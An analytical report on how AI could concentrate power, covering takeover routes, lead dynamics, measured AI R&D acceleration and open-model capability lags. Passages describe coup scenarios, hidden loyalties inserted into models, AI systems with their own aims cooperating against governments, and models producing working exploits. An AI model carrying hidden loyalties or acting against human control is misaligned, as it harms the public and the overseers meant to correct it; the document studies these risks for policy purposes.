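Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *Could a company overpower nations?*, explains how exclusive access could arise even though the top companies are now close together. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have been within a few months of one another on the relevant trends for the last couple of years. But if AI made AI research ten times faster, a three-month lead would equal two and a half years of progress at today's speed. Cotra therefore thinks there is a good chance that a company slightly ahead at the right moment would soon have AI vastly more powerful than its competitors', though she says this depends heavily on how fast the acceleration is.

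A lead on this scale would matter because people will increasingly need AI to defend themselves against AI. Software developers already use it to find and repair weaknesses that other AI systems could exploit, and auditors may need it to detect automated fraud. This works while the defenders' systems are about as good as the attackers'. If one company's AI were far better than any other, the police and the army could defend themselves against it only by using that company's AI. Cotra compares a government that relied on AI loyal to a company's chief executive with one staffed by foreign double agents. The company could also refuse to sell its best AI and use it to develop weapons that threatened the US military.

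Keeping several companies level with one another would prevent this, but Cotra thinks that would be hard to arrange and would leave developers less time for safety work. She favours two rules instead. Companies would have to offer for sale any model they use internally. They would also have to train their models to obey the law rather than the company, with internal controls to stop the chief executive or anyone else from secretly training them otherwise. Outside inspectors would need to verify that companies follow both rules.

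The first rule would end the delay between a company's own use of a model and everyone else's. Governments, rivals and critics could all buy access to the model the company used, but not as much of it. If the company kept 80% of its chips for its own projects, all its customers together would share the remaining 20%. Regulators would also have to decide what counts as the same model, since companies could sell a restricted version and keep an unrestricted one. Rivals could use distillation to learn from a model as soon as it went on sale, which would tighten the race, an outcome Cotra wants to avoid.

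The rule would also mean that a company with a model exceptionally good at hacking would have to either sell it to the public or stop using it internally. Stopping internal use would slow the company's own research, which some people would count as an advantage. One reader commented on Cotra's essay that it might be better not to automate AI research in the first place, which would avoid these trade-offs.

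Training models to obey the law would protect even people without access to advanced AI, because the models would refuse to take part in a coup. It would directly address the risk of models obeying one leader, and the internal controls would make hidden loyalties harder to insert. But Forethought points out that some steps towards a coup, such as inserting a hidden loyalty, may not be illegal. In a constitutional crisis, a president and a court might each claim that the law was on their side. The rule would also be hard to maintain in open-weight models, since anyone who can retrain a model can remove its obedience to the law.

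A small group could also gain control without breaking any law. In the interview with Hadshar, 80,000 Hours described an America in which people are growing rich from AI and elect whichever candidate offers them the most, while a few oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment and shape what people believe. AI that obeyed the law would not prevent this. Wide access might help a little by helping critics investigate, but only if enough voters wanted to know what they found.

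### The dangers of wide access

Wide access increases the number of people who could misuse a capability. Suppose 10 million people can use a model that makes a catastrophic attack possible, and in a given year one in 10 million of them tries and succeeds. There would be one attack a year on average. If only 1,000 people had access and they were no more dangerous than the rest, there would be one every 10,000 years. But if restrictions left ten people in a position to seize power, each with a 1% chance of doing so in a given year, the chance of a takeover that year would be nearly 10%. These numbers are invented, and trials of misuse cannot supply the real ones, because they measure how much a model helps people with a task and not how many people would attempt an attack. The example only shows how restrictions can make attacks less likely but a takeover more likely, since they leave fewer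 people able to resist those who still have access.

The size of each danger also depends on the field. Wide access probably protects people better against cyberattacks than against biological weapons. Defenders can use the same models as attackers in cyberattacks, but Amodei expects a defence against biological weapons to take years.

Wide access can also tighten the race between developers. A company with a six-month lead can test a new model for four months and still release it first. If rivals could copy its work and cut the lead to two months, the same testing would put it two months behind. Cotra argues more generally that a tighter race leaves less slack for keeping AI under human control, and the danger is that AI systems themselves would take over. She suggests that if the systems running the American and Chinese militaries both had aims of their own, they might cooperate against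 both governments. Spreading access across more countries would not prevent that if developers everywhere trained their systems in similar ways.

A lead gives a company time for safety work, but the company could instead use the six months to extend its lead. Developers could also gain time by agreeing to slow down together, in which case none of them would need a lead. But such an agreement is easier to reach and check among five developers than among five hundred, and open weights would give more groups a starting point for building advanced systems.

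Restricting access may not work either. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano wants developers to pause progress in frontier algorithms until their security and safety methods improve. According to thezvi's *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, he fears that if a company built very powerful AI and delayed its release for safety reasons, it would have a good chance of being leaked or stolen. A theft would not give the public access. If a foreign intelligence service stole the weights, only that service and the developer would have access, and neither would answer to the people it could threaten.

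Supporters of openness reply instead that restricting access for safety produces the concentration of power that people should be trying to prevent. Konwinski's essay against leaving the frontier to a few companies takes this position. Forethought's account of how access could narrow gives the reply considerable support. It expects companies to withhold dangerous capabilities from the public and then from their own staff, and governments to centralise development to improve security. Each step has a safety reason, but together they could leave a few executives or officials with capabilities that nobody else has.

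Noahpinion describes how the leaders could also profit. Anthropic delayed the general release of its Mythos model because it was so good at hacking, and planned to use the time to repair critical software. Attackers and defenders both need the best model they can get, so each side may have to keep paying for the latest one. A developer that decides who gets such a model first therefore gains revenue as well as influence, even if its reasons are good.

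The reply is strongest against restrictions that exempt the people at the top. It is weaker against a restriction that also binds the chief executive and the president and lets independent bodies use the model and report what they find. But such a restriction is harder to enforce, because the people it binds are often the ones who would have to enforce it.

### The routes to control and their estimated chances

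Most of these arguments describe what could happen without saying how likely it is. *Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026), published in Forethought's newsletter in November, tries to estimate how likely the main routes are. It puts the chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future at about 23%. This figure assumes that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, arrives this century and that developers have solved alignment, so that AI systems reliably do what the people in charge of them intend.

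Most of the 23% involves a head of government. In one of the two largest routes, an autocracy overtakes the democracies in AI. Its ruler already faces few checks at home, and a large enough advantage in AI could make the country dominant abroad. According to Forethought's report on coups, very rapid AI development could give one country such extreme superiority over all others that whoever controlled its government could in effect control the rest of the world.

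In the other major route, the head of a democratic government joins forces with a leading AI company. The politician has legal authority and command of the army and police, while the company has the most capable AI. In one scenario from Forethought's coup report, a head of government brings frontier AI development under a new agency and keeps personal access to its best systems. These systems help him win elections by large margins, monitor the public and selectively prosecute opponents. He then uses a cyberattack, which he blames on a foreign power, to justify emergency powers, and finally dissolves the legislature.

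Routes in which the head of an AI company acts without a government add up to only about 8%, roughly a third of the total. The main reason nonplus gives is that the company's own government could notice the company's growing power and put an end to it.

These are one person's judgements. nonplus describes the method as a mixture of gut estimates and a simple model built on more detailed gut estimates, and gives wide ranges. Breaking a question into parts can expose a mistake, but the result still depends on guesses. If a route needs four things to happen and each has a 50% chance, the route has a chance of about 6%. At 60% each, the chance is 13%. Few people could confidently choose between 50% and 60%, but the choice doubles the result. The ranking of the routes may be more reliable than the total, because it rests on an argument about who can stop whom.

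The 23% also applies only if both assumptions come true. Someone who thought there was a 50% chance that both would could halve it to about 12%, but would then have to add the risk of concentrated power in all the other cases to get an overall forecast.

### Can governments stop a company?

The argument that governments can check companies is fairly strong. A government can send police to a data centre, cut off its electricity or take over the company, and no AI company has an army. The largest countries also have far higher incomes than any company.

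Britain's East India Company, which Mukunda calls the first company-state, began as a trading firm in 1600 and came to rule much of India. It minted coins, collected taxes and ran courts. Its army of about 260,000 was roughly twice the size of Britain's, and its soldiers swore loyalty to the company, not the crown. Britain broke the company's power by taking over its land and army after the Indian uprising of 1857. By then the company had plundered and governed much of India for more than a century, and had raised taxes in Bengal during a famine that killed at least a million people. In the 1770s almost a quarter of the members of the House of Commons owned its shares or received money from it, which may help explain why Britain took so long to act. So a state stopped a company stronger than any AI developer today, but only long after the harm to the company's subjects was plain.

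A modern government might have only months to act. Until now, building an army has been slow and visible because it takes many people. Forethought describes a scenario in which a company automates its own research and then its whole workforce, invents years' worth of technology in months, and builds factories and general-purpose robots. When the government tries to break it up as a monopoly, the chief executive has the robots make thousands of small drones to attack the country's leaders. Until then, the company has looked like a very successful manufacturer. The government could see it growing, as nonplus expects, and still misjudge when to act. It might also know little about the company's best AI, since in April 2025 no rule required developers to disclose publicly what their internal models could do.

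Governments must also want to use their power. *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026) criticises the accord that President Trump and the heads of leading technology companies signed in September 2026. The accord recommends internal controls and leaves audits to the companies' own boards, and no public authority receives the reports or can impose penalties. This is evidence about one administration's choices, and the US government could still pass a stricter law. That may become harder once its army and police depend on the companies' products.

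If a government stops a company by taking control of its AI, the government could then use that AI to gain decisive power itself. Linch, a commenter on Cotra's essay, argued that partial or full nationalisation was much more likely than a takeover by a company, and that the executive branch might then decide whose wishes the models served. According to Obsolete's *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, Amodei told CBS he was worried that a lone government might misuse AI as readily as a lone company. He suggested joint oversight by several democratically elected governments, and said it would take years to arrange. Forethought advises governments to avoid merging AI development into one project unless they need to do so to reduce other risks.

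### What the routes imply for open release

Publishing a model's weights could help most against a company acting alone, because its power would rest on having AI that others lacked. But nonplus estimates that these routes contribute only 8 of the 23 percentage points, so if open release eliminated them completely and changed nothing else, a 15% chance would remain. Some of the protection against companies would also be possible without open release, since a government can obtain a company's best model by contract or by law.

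Whether open models help or hinder an ambitious autocracy depends on who is ahead. If developers in democracies lead and publish their weights, the autocracy can download them and save years of work. If the autocracy leads, it has little reason to publish its own best models, but open models from elsewhere would help other countries stay close behind.

An alliance between a head of government and a company would be harder to counter. Open models would give opposition parties, courts and journalists capable AI that the company could not withdraw. But the alliance could keep a better model for itself, and the government could outlaw the open models or seize the computers running them. Open release would help most early on, while courts still had the power to protect the models' users.

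The estimate also leaves out one of the main risks of openness, that a tighter race could stop developers from solving alignment, because nonplus assumes they have solved it. Nobody has measured how open release would affect the chance of solving alignment or the chance of a takeover by a small group. But suppose superintelligence arrives, and the chance of solving alignment is 80% with restricted access. The chance of a takeover by a small group is then 23% of 80%, or about 18%. Adding the 20% chance of unsolved alignment gives a total risk of 38%. Now suppose open release lowers the 23% to 18% but also lowers the chance of solving alignment to 70%. The takeover risk falls to about 13%, but the risk of unsolved alignment rises to 30%, so the total rises to 43%. If open release lowered the chance of solving alignment only to 78%, the total would fall to 36%, and openness would be the safer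 choice.

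## Mathematical models: does a lead grow or close?

Suppose the capability of the best AI doubles every four months and a follower reaches each level four months after the leader. The follower is always one doubling behind. If progress becomes ten times faster and the follower is still four months behind, the leader's capability doubles ten times in those four months, which puts it about 1,000 times ahead (2^10 = 1,024). Cotra's concern about a company that leads by only a few months depends on this arithmetic.

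The factor of 1,000 measures capability, not power. Capability is often measured by how long a skilled person would need to do the tasks that a model can complete about half the time. If the follower's model could do a week's work on its own, the leader's could do about twenty years' work. That might be a great advantage in designing a weapon, but the leader would still need chips and money, and the state would have to be unable or unwilling to stop it.

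The example assumes the lag stays at four months, but it could shrink if the follower learns from the leader, or grow if the leader has more compute.

### The research feedback loop

Economists describe research with an equation for the production of ideas, which Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, apply to AI. Let A be the level of a developer's software, meaning how efficiently its methods turn compute into capability. If a new method reaches the same capability with half the training compute, A doubles. The equation is:

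increase in A per year = L^λ × A^(1−β)

L is the amount of research effort. The exponent λ (lambda) is the return to effort, so doubling the effort multiplies progress by 2^λ. λ is below 1 if, for example, researchers duplicate one another's work. The exponent β (beta) measures how fast ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, L^λ × A^(−β), which falls as A rises unless research effort keeps growing. Industries from farming to semiconductors have needed ever more researchers to keep improving at the same rate. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2025 estimate by Forethought's Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson that AI software follows the same pattern, so progress would not keep accelerating on its own without a further feedback loop.

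AI that does research could supply that loop. With a fixed stock of chips, better software lets a developer run more or better AI researchers. If AI does all the research and L rises in proportion to A, the growth rate becomes proportional to A^(λ−β). Progress then speeds up if λ/β is greater than 1, even without more people or chips.

The table shows three invented cases in which the first doubling of A takes four months.

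| λ | β | Time for ten doublings | Length of the tenth doubling | Leader's advantage at that point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 23 months | 1.1 months | 8 times |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 40 months | 4 months | 2 times |
| 0.6 | 0.8 | 81 months | 14 months | 1.2 times |

The last column compares a leader with a follower that has equal compute, starts four months later and learns nothing from the leader. The same equation describes both, so in every row the follower repeats the leader's path four months late. The leader's advantage grows when progress accelerates, because it fits more and more doublings into four months, and fades when progress slows, because it achieves less and less in that time.

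A leader with more chips would do better than this. A follower with a quarter of the leader's chips could run only a quarter as many AI researchers. With λ at 0.7, it would progress 38% as fast as the leader did from the same level, and would fall further behind every year even in the middle row.

In the first row, each doubling takes 13% less time than the one before. Taken literally, the equation gives infinite capability after 31 months, which is what Cunningham and colleagues mean by an "intelligence explosion". Real progress would reach some limit first, but capability could grow a great deal before then.

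Estimates of λ/β do not show which row is realistic. If progress has been steady, the ratio equals the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues use estimates that both have tripled every year, which puts the ratio at 1, on the border. They also list an estimate that efficiency improves tenfold a year, which would raise the ratio to about 2.1. If research effort had grown fourfold a year and efficiency threefold, the ratio would be 0.8.

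### Scarce compute and other limits

The simple equation leaves out the compute that researchers need to test ideas. Suppose a team spends six weeks of a ten-week project thinking and writing code, and the other four waiting for experiments. AI that did the thinking and coding a hundred times faster would cut the project to just over four weeks, a speed-up of about 2.5 times. Making the AI even faster would barely help, because the experiments would still take four weeks.

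Experiments use much of the compute in AI research. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI spent only 10% of its research compute on final training runs and the rest on experiments. Better AI might choose experiments more wisely or learn as much from smaller ones. Whitfill and Wu, two of Cunningham's co-authors, have tried to measure how much extra researchers can make up for scarce compute, but their results were inconclusive.

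Progress could also speed up for a while and then stall. Suppose training has two steps that each use half the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Cutting that step's compute a hundredfold would leave the other step unchanged, so overall efficiency would less than double. Cunningham and colleagues call such a burst a "growth spurt" and expect AI to help most where it can check its results with few resources. A spurt could still matter to a rival or a government, because a leader needs its advantage only long enough to use it.

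For the same reason, AI might improve quickly at writing software and solving mathematical problems but slowly at work whose results are harder to check. A developer whose lead was in easily checked work would not necessarily dominate the economy. But AI might also improve quickly at hacking, since an attacker usually finds out at once whether a break-in has worked.

These limits make a runaway feedback loop less likely, but they would not necessarily help followers. If progress depends on experiments, the developer with the most chips can run the most experiments. Better models also bring in revenue, which pays for more chips. Cunningham and colleagues think this economic loop is already operating within individual companies, though they expect economic loops to be slower than the software loop. But a lead that depended on chips would be harder to copy than one that depended on methods,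 because methods can leak.

### What openness changes

Knowledge reaches followers through published research, open weights, distillation, employees who change jobs, and theft. A simple model shows how much difference this makes. Let G be the gap between leader and follower, counted in doublings. Each year the leader's own research adds d more doublings than the follower's own research does. Leaks close the gap at a rate k, so a larger gap closes faster because the follower has more to learn:

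change in G per year = d − k × G

The gap stops changing when G equals d/k, the leader's extra growth divided by the rate at which knowledge leaks.

The numbers below are again invented. Suppose the leader's research produces three doublings a year and the follower's own research would produce two, so d is 1. If k is also 1, the gap settles at one doubling, and the follower then grows as fast as the leader, four months behind it. A k of 1 means that leaks would halve the gap in about eight months if the two developers' own research were equally fast.

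| Pace of research | Leader's extra doublings a year (d) | Leak rate (k) | Gap in doublings | Leader's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 times |
| Ordinary | 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 1.4 times |
| Ten times faster | 10 | 1 | 10 | about 1,000 times |
| Ten times faster | 10 | 2 | 5 | 32 times |
| Ten times faster | 10 | 10 | 1 | 2 times |

Openness raises the leak rate, k. At the ordinary pace of research, doubling the leak rate brings the two developers almost level. If research becomes ten times faster for both, the same doubling cuts the leader's advantage from about 1,000 times to 32 times, which is still a very large lead. To restore the gap that existed at the ordinary pace, leaks would also have to become ten times faster, closing half of any gap in 25 days.

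Some leaks might speed up, because a follower's AI could read a paper and reproduce its method within hours. Knowledge that spreads when engineers change employers would not, since they have to give notice however fast the research is going. Openly releasing weights helps more the sooner it happens. If the leader made 30 doublings a year and published each model two months after finishing it, the best public model would be five doublings behind the leader's.

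Openness can also lower d, because better models can help followers improve their own research. But they would still be short of chips, so even immediate release would not make their research as fast as the leader's.

Leaders also have reasons to reduce leakage as their research speeds up. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, studied how much AI was accelerating research at Anthropic. Before METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic founder, said in a statement that appeared in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that the details were commercially sensitive and that releasing them risked "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". Slowing the leaks may make everyone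 safer by holding back a race, as he argues, but it also preserves Anthropic's lead.

The model probably overstates how much openness helps when the gap is large. It assumes that a follower can use whatever it learns, but a method designed for a million chips may be of little use to a follower with a thousand. In that case, k would fall as the gap widened, and the gap might never settle.

### The case for convergence

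Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that performance could converge even as the leaders keep spending more, because developers get diminishing returns from making models larger. "Meek" models, those trained or run with limited resources, would then perform nearly as well as the best, which could make AI more democratic.

The reasoning holds even if the leader keeps its advantage in compute. Suppose a model's avoidable errors halve each time its compute rises a hundredfold, and the leader always has a hundred times as much compute as the follower. At first the follower gets 40% of questions wrong and the leader 20%. After both raise their compute a hundredfold, the figures are 20% and 10%. After they do so again, the figures are 10% and 5%, so the leader's margin has shrunk from 20 percentage points to 5.

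As two models improve, the gap between their error rates can shrink, and this smaller gap matters to someone who wants a reliable answer to a medical question. On long tasks, however, the leader can keep its advantage because errors accumulate. Suppose any mistake ruins a task. On a task of twenty steps, a model that fails at 10% of steps succeeds 12% of the time, and one that fails at 5% succeeds 36% of the time. Once the error rates have fallen to 2% and 1%, the models differ by only one percentage point per step. But on a task of a hundred steps, the follower succeeds 13% of the time and the leader 37%, so the leader's advantage on the hardest feasible tasks has hardly changed.

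More efficient training methods also help both followers and leaders. Cunningham and colleagues use an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls by two thirds each year. At that rate, a model that takes 81 units of compute to train today would take one unit in four years, which would bring it within reach of many more developers. But a leader that still had 81 units could by then train a model that would take 6,561 units today. Wider access therefore protects people better against an attacker with last year's model than against one with a model that nobody else has.

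The gains may not even be equal. Another 2025 study led by Gundlach, which Cunningham and colleagues discuss, found that methods for the first main stage of training improved 2.5-fold a year for the largest models but only 1.5-fold for small ones. Over four years, those rates compound to about 39-fold and fivefold. The difference may be partly because developers who expected to have more compute each year had reason to seek methods suited to large models. If compute stopped growing, more developers might work on methods suited to small models.

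The arguments for convergence and for a growing lead depend on similar unknowns. A fixed lag matters less each year if returns diminish quickly, as in the bottom row of the first table, but it matters more if AI improves its own software fast enough to more than offset the diminishing returns. *Meek Models* describes what happens if AI continues to be scaled up in the current way, and a strong research feedback loop would change how AI develops.

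### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

AI does not yet do all the research, so λ/β alone is not enough to determine whether a self-sustaining acceleration has begun. Cunningham and colleagues also estimate how much each improvement in AI adds to research. They measure improvement with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests on one scale. By their figures, tripling software efficiency raises a model's score by about 7 points. If λ/β is 1, progress sustains its own acceleration only if those 7 points more than triple the effective research effort, an increase of more than roughly 15% per point.

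Cunningham and colleagues found that the evidence up to July 2026 fell short of the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration. Anthropic's models gained 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8. In a survey, the company's engineers said that Claude made them about four times as productive. Even if that were true and the earlier model had given them no help, productivity would have risen by only 9% per point. The researchers think fourfold is very likely too high, and a faster engineer does not speed up every part of research. But an average over 16 points could hide a recent rise. If the whole gain had come in the last 8 points, it would have been 19% per point, which is above the threshold. The researchers expect the gain per point to be rising and do not rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

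Estimates of the actual pace of progress rose during 2026. After Anthropic announced Mythos in the spring, Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, thought an acceleration might have begun but that it was too early to tell. In August, Anthropic reported publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. A private version of the report gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. In September, the documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 put the acceleration at 1.5 times or more, and the documentation for Haiku 5.5 later put it at 1.7.

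Whether the figure is slightly above or below two makes little difference to a follower, but it matters for safety rules that depend on a threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the company's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed its early-warning threshold.

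METR's assessment, published on 5 November, is the best outside evidence so far. Its staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, with access to internal data and about fifteen interviews. They found that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's overall judgement that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's guess that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration.

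The finding has several weaknesses. The index covers well-specified tasks that a computer can grade, so performance on real work may have improved less. Progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the change. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, depending on how the data are analysed. Outsiders cannot check much of the evidence because Anthropic removed it. METR took no payment from Anthropic but accepted free use of its models.

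Measurements of individual productivity are much less informative. In informal polls, Anthropic's employees estimated that the latest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence, and METR (2026) had already criticised Anthropic in May for relying on a small staff survey with poorly framed questions. If employees had become 12 times as productive while progress only doubled, the remaining bottlenecks must have cancelled most of the gain. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, looked instead at the amount of code Anthropic's contributors merged per day, which was eight times as much as in 2021–2024. He inferred that coding agents had more than doubled researchers' output. Some of his colleagues disagree, and the inference assumes that each line of code is as useful as before.

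A doubled pace does not prove that the acceleration is self-sustaining, because developers have also been putting far more AI labour into research. OpenAI said in July that the share of its research compute going to internal AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. If a similar surge caused Anthropic's acceleration, progress could slow again once the surge ends. METR saw no sign of a major bottleneck in the next twelve months, but it was not confident and had changed its mind several times during the study.

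Christiano takes the doubling more seriously because it is a net result that already includes diminishing returns and scarce compute. According to thezvi, he thinks ten years of progress in one year is possible, which is the tenfold pace in the examples above. Earlier forecasts were more cautious. In a METR survey in August 2025, experts gave a median 20% chance that progress would triple in speed by 2029, and skilled forecasters gave 8%. The survey defined progress as the combined growth of compute and software efficiency. A doubling by October 2026 would make those chances look low, although METR measured progress differently.

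Whether Anthropic's lead is growing depends on how much its rivals have accelerated too. Bot Mutiny reports that METR's estimate of the acceleration fell from 1.9 to 1.4 when it included models from all developers. This could mean that Anthropic is pulling away. METR says that Anthropic's earlier scores may instead have been too low, or that its models may be less closely tuned to the tests than other companies' are.

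Suppose the difference is real, and that in the leakage example the leader's research becomes twice as fast and the follower's 1.4 times as fast. The leader's research then adds 3.2 more doublings a year than the follower's, and its lead grows from twofold to about ninefold. Leaks would have to become more than three times as fast to restore the original gap. If both developers' research had doubled in speed, the lead would have grown only to fourfold.

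Outsiders would find it hard to tell these cases apart. METR's figure was higher than Anthropic's earlier 1.7 because it included new models that Anthropic had not released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three such models, which finished training between July and October. According to thezvi, someone looking only at public models could still argue that progress had jumped once with Mythos and otherwise kept its old pace.

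## Measurements: how far open models trail the best closed ones

Outsiders can compare released models much more easily than they can compare the pace of research inside companies. To measure a capability lag, researchers give many models the same tests and combine the results into one score per model. They then find when closed models passed the best open-weight model's current score.

The scoring borrows from school examinations. CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, treats models as students and test tasks as exam questions. Each model has an ability θ (theta), each task has a difficulty δ (delta), and the model's chance of success is:

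p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty by finding the values that best fit all the results. A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty succeeds half the time, and every additional 200 points of ability roughly triples the odds of success. In April 2026, CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, at 800 points and OpenAI's closed GPT-5.5 at 1,260. On a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro completes half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time.

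### A worked example

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI development, publishes the data behind its Capabilities Index. The table shows one open-weight model, Kimi K2.6 from the Chinese company Moonshot, and some earlier closed models.

| Model | Weights | Released | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Closed | 7 August 2025 | 150.00 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Closed | 18 November 2025 | 153.45 |
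| GPT-5.2 | Closed | 11 December 2025 | 153.72 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Closed | 5 March 2026 | 157.73 |
| Kimi K2.6 | Open | 20 April 2026 | 151.60 |

Kimi K2.6 scored slightly higher than GPT-5, which led the index until Gemini 3 Pro overtook it on 18 November. Kimi K2.6 came out 153 days later, so it was five months behind, counting from when closed models passed its level. Counting from the August release of GPT-5, the closed model it most resembles, is also legitimate and gives a lag of more than eight months.

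Epoch counts the shorter way and allows for error in the scores by recalculating the index many times from random samples of the test results. An open model counts as level with a closed one if it scores higher in at least 5% of these recalculations. If Kimi K2.6 met this threshold against Gemini 3 Pro but not against GPT-5.2, the count would start on 11 December and the lag would be just over four months. The lag grows by a day each day until the next good open model appears, so Epoch calculates it for every day of the period and takes the average.

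Epoch AI found that open models trailed the best closed ones by an average of three months from January 2023 to October 2025. From January to late May 2026, the average was four months, or six if an open model had to score strictly higher than the closed one to count as catching up. The choice of rule therefore affects the measured lag more than the choice of period does.

The average gap in 2026 was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart. An open developer improving at OpenAI's pace would need about that long to gain 8 points, so "four months behind" understates the lag.

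### Why estimates range from three months to ten

CAISI estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro trailed the best closed models by about eight months, twice Epoch's average, but much of the difference comes from how they count the months. CAISI found the model about as capable as GPT-5, which had come out eight months earlier. Epoch placed Kimi K2.6, released the same week as DeepSeek V4 Pro, at nearly the same level. Counting from November, when GPT-5 lost the lead, would reduce CAISI's estimate to about five months.

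The measured gap also depends on which tests are used. Developers can train a model on questions that resemble a public test, or on the test questions themselves, which raises its score more than its ability. Keeping the questions secret makes this harder. In CAISI's evaluation, DeepSeek V4 Pro solved 74% of a public set of software problems and Anthropic's Opus 4.6 solved 79%. On PortBench, a software test that CAISI keeps private, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 44% and Opus 4.6 scored 60%. On the tests DeepSeek chose for its own report, its model was roughly level with closed models that were only two months old.

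*How far behind are open models*, by the team that runs a coding test called WeirdML, looked for the same pattern in 17 tests. The team set score thresholds, usually at every 5%, and measured the time between the first closed model crossing each one and the first open model doing so. For example, OpenAI's o1-preview crossed several thresholds in September 2024, and DeepSeek-R1 crossed them 4.3 months later. The team found a current lag of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten months on private ones.

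The figure from private tests may overstate the gap. Testers who want to keep their questions secret often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, whose set-up can slightly impair the models' performance. OpenAI also had some access to FrontierMath, one of the private tests, which may have raised closed models' scores. But the team speculates that the gap on real work is even larger, because the big closed developers get more feedback from business customers.

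Different measurements of the same model can give quite different lags. The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis and found that GLM-5.2 matched a closed model from 3.4 months earlier. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found it most similar overall to GPT-5.2, which was six months old.

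The methods give such different results that it is hard to say whether the lag is growing. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* reports that open models took more than a year to match GPT-4 on WeirdML, so the four months that DeepSeek-R1 took were a great improvement. The study of 17 tests found that the lag has grown since then, on both public and private tests. CAISI also finds that the United States is pulling away from China. But The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* reports that the index from Artificial Analysis shows a fairly steady gap, and suggests that CAISI may have a political agenda. CAISI did commit to its tests before seeing the results, so it could not have picked them for their outcome.

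### Hacking

Government institutes have studied hacking more closely than most other capabilities. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro on 70 short tasks, ranging from ones a technically trained beginner could do to ones that need an expert. GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models released four months earlier, and DeepSeek V4 Pro about as well as one released five months earlier.

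AISI also had the models attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than a seven-month-old closed model that had not been among the best at hacking. AISI put the overall lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for open models released in the first nine months of 2025.

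AISI warns against drawing conclusions from these results about other capabilities, and says the results do not predict whether open models will repeat the large jump that the closed models Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. A lag measured by looking back covers only the gaps that open models have already closed. After a sudden jump by the leading models, the measured lag can therefore stay short for months even though open models have not yet matched the jump.

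*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July, was better than GLM-5.2 but far behind the best US models. One task was to turn known flaws in the Chrome browser's code into working attacks. Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 24%, while the leading US models averaged 76%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Kimi K3 produced no attacks of the most serious kind, which let the attacker run any code on the target, while the leading models produced them for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. In the simulated network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading models, and completed the attack in one of ten attempts.

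Yet NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reports that Kimi K3 topped Arena's coding leaderboard within hours of its launch. By that measure, the lag had briefly disappeared. Whether open models can protect people from a more powerful opponent may therefore depend on which capability the protection requires.

Later figures are less favourable to open models. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag in hacking at six to seven months, with Z.ai's GLM-5.3 as the best open model. In late November, Ahmed (2026) reported in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models in general might fall up to nine months behind.

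These comparisons can mislead people about what the public can do. The institutes switched off some of the US models' safeguards to measure the models' full ability, but customers get versions with the safeguards on. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. A person without special permission might therefore get more help with hacking from an open model that is months behind than from the best closed one. A model that is behind can still be dangerous. Epoch reported that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users had received the fixes, for about $1,000 each.

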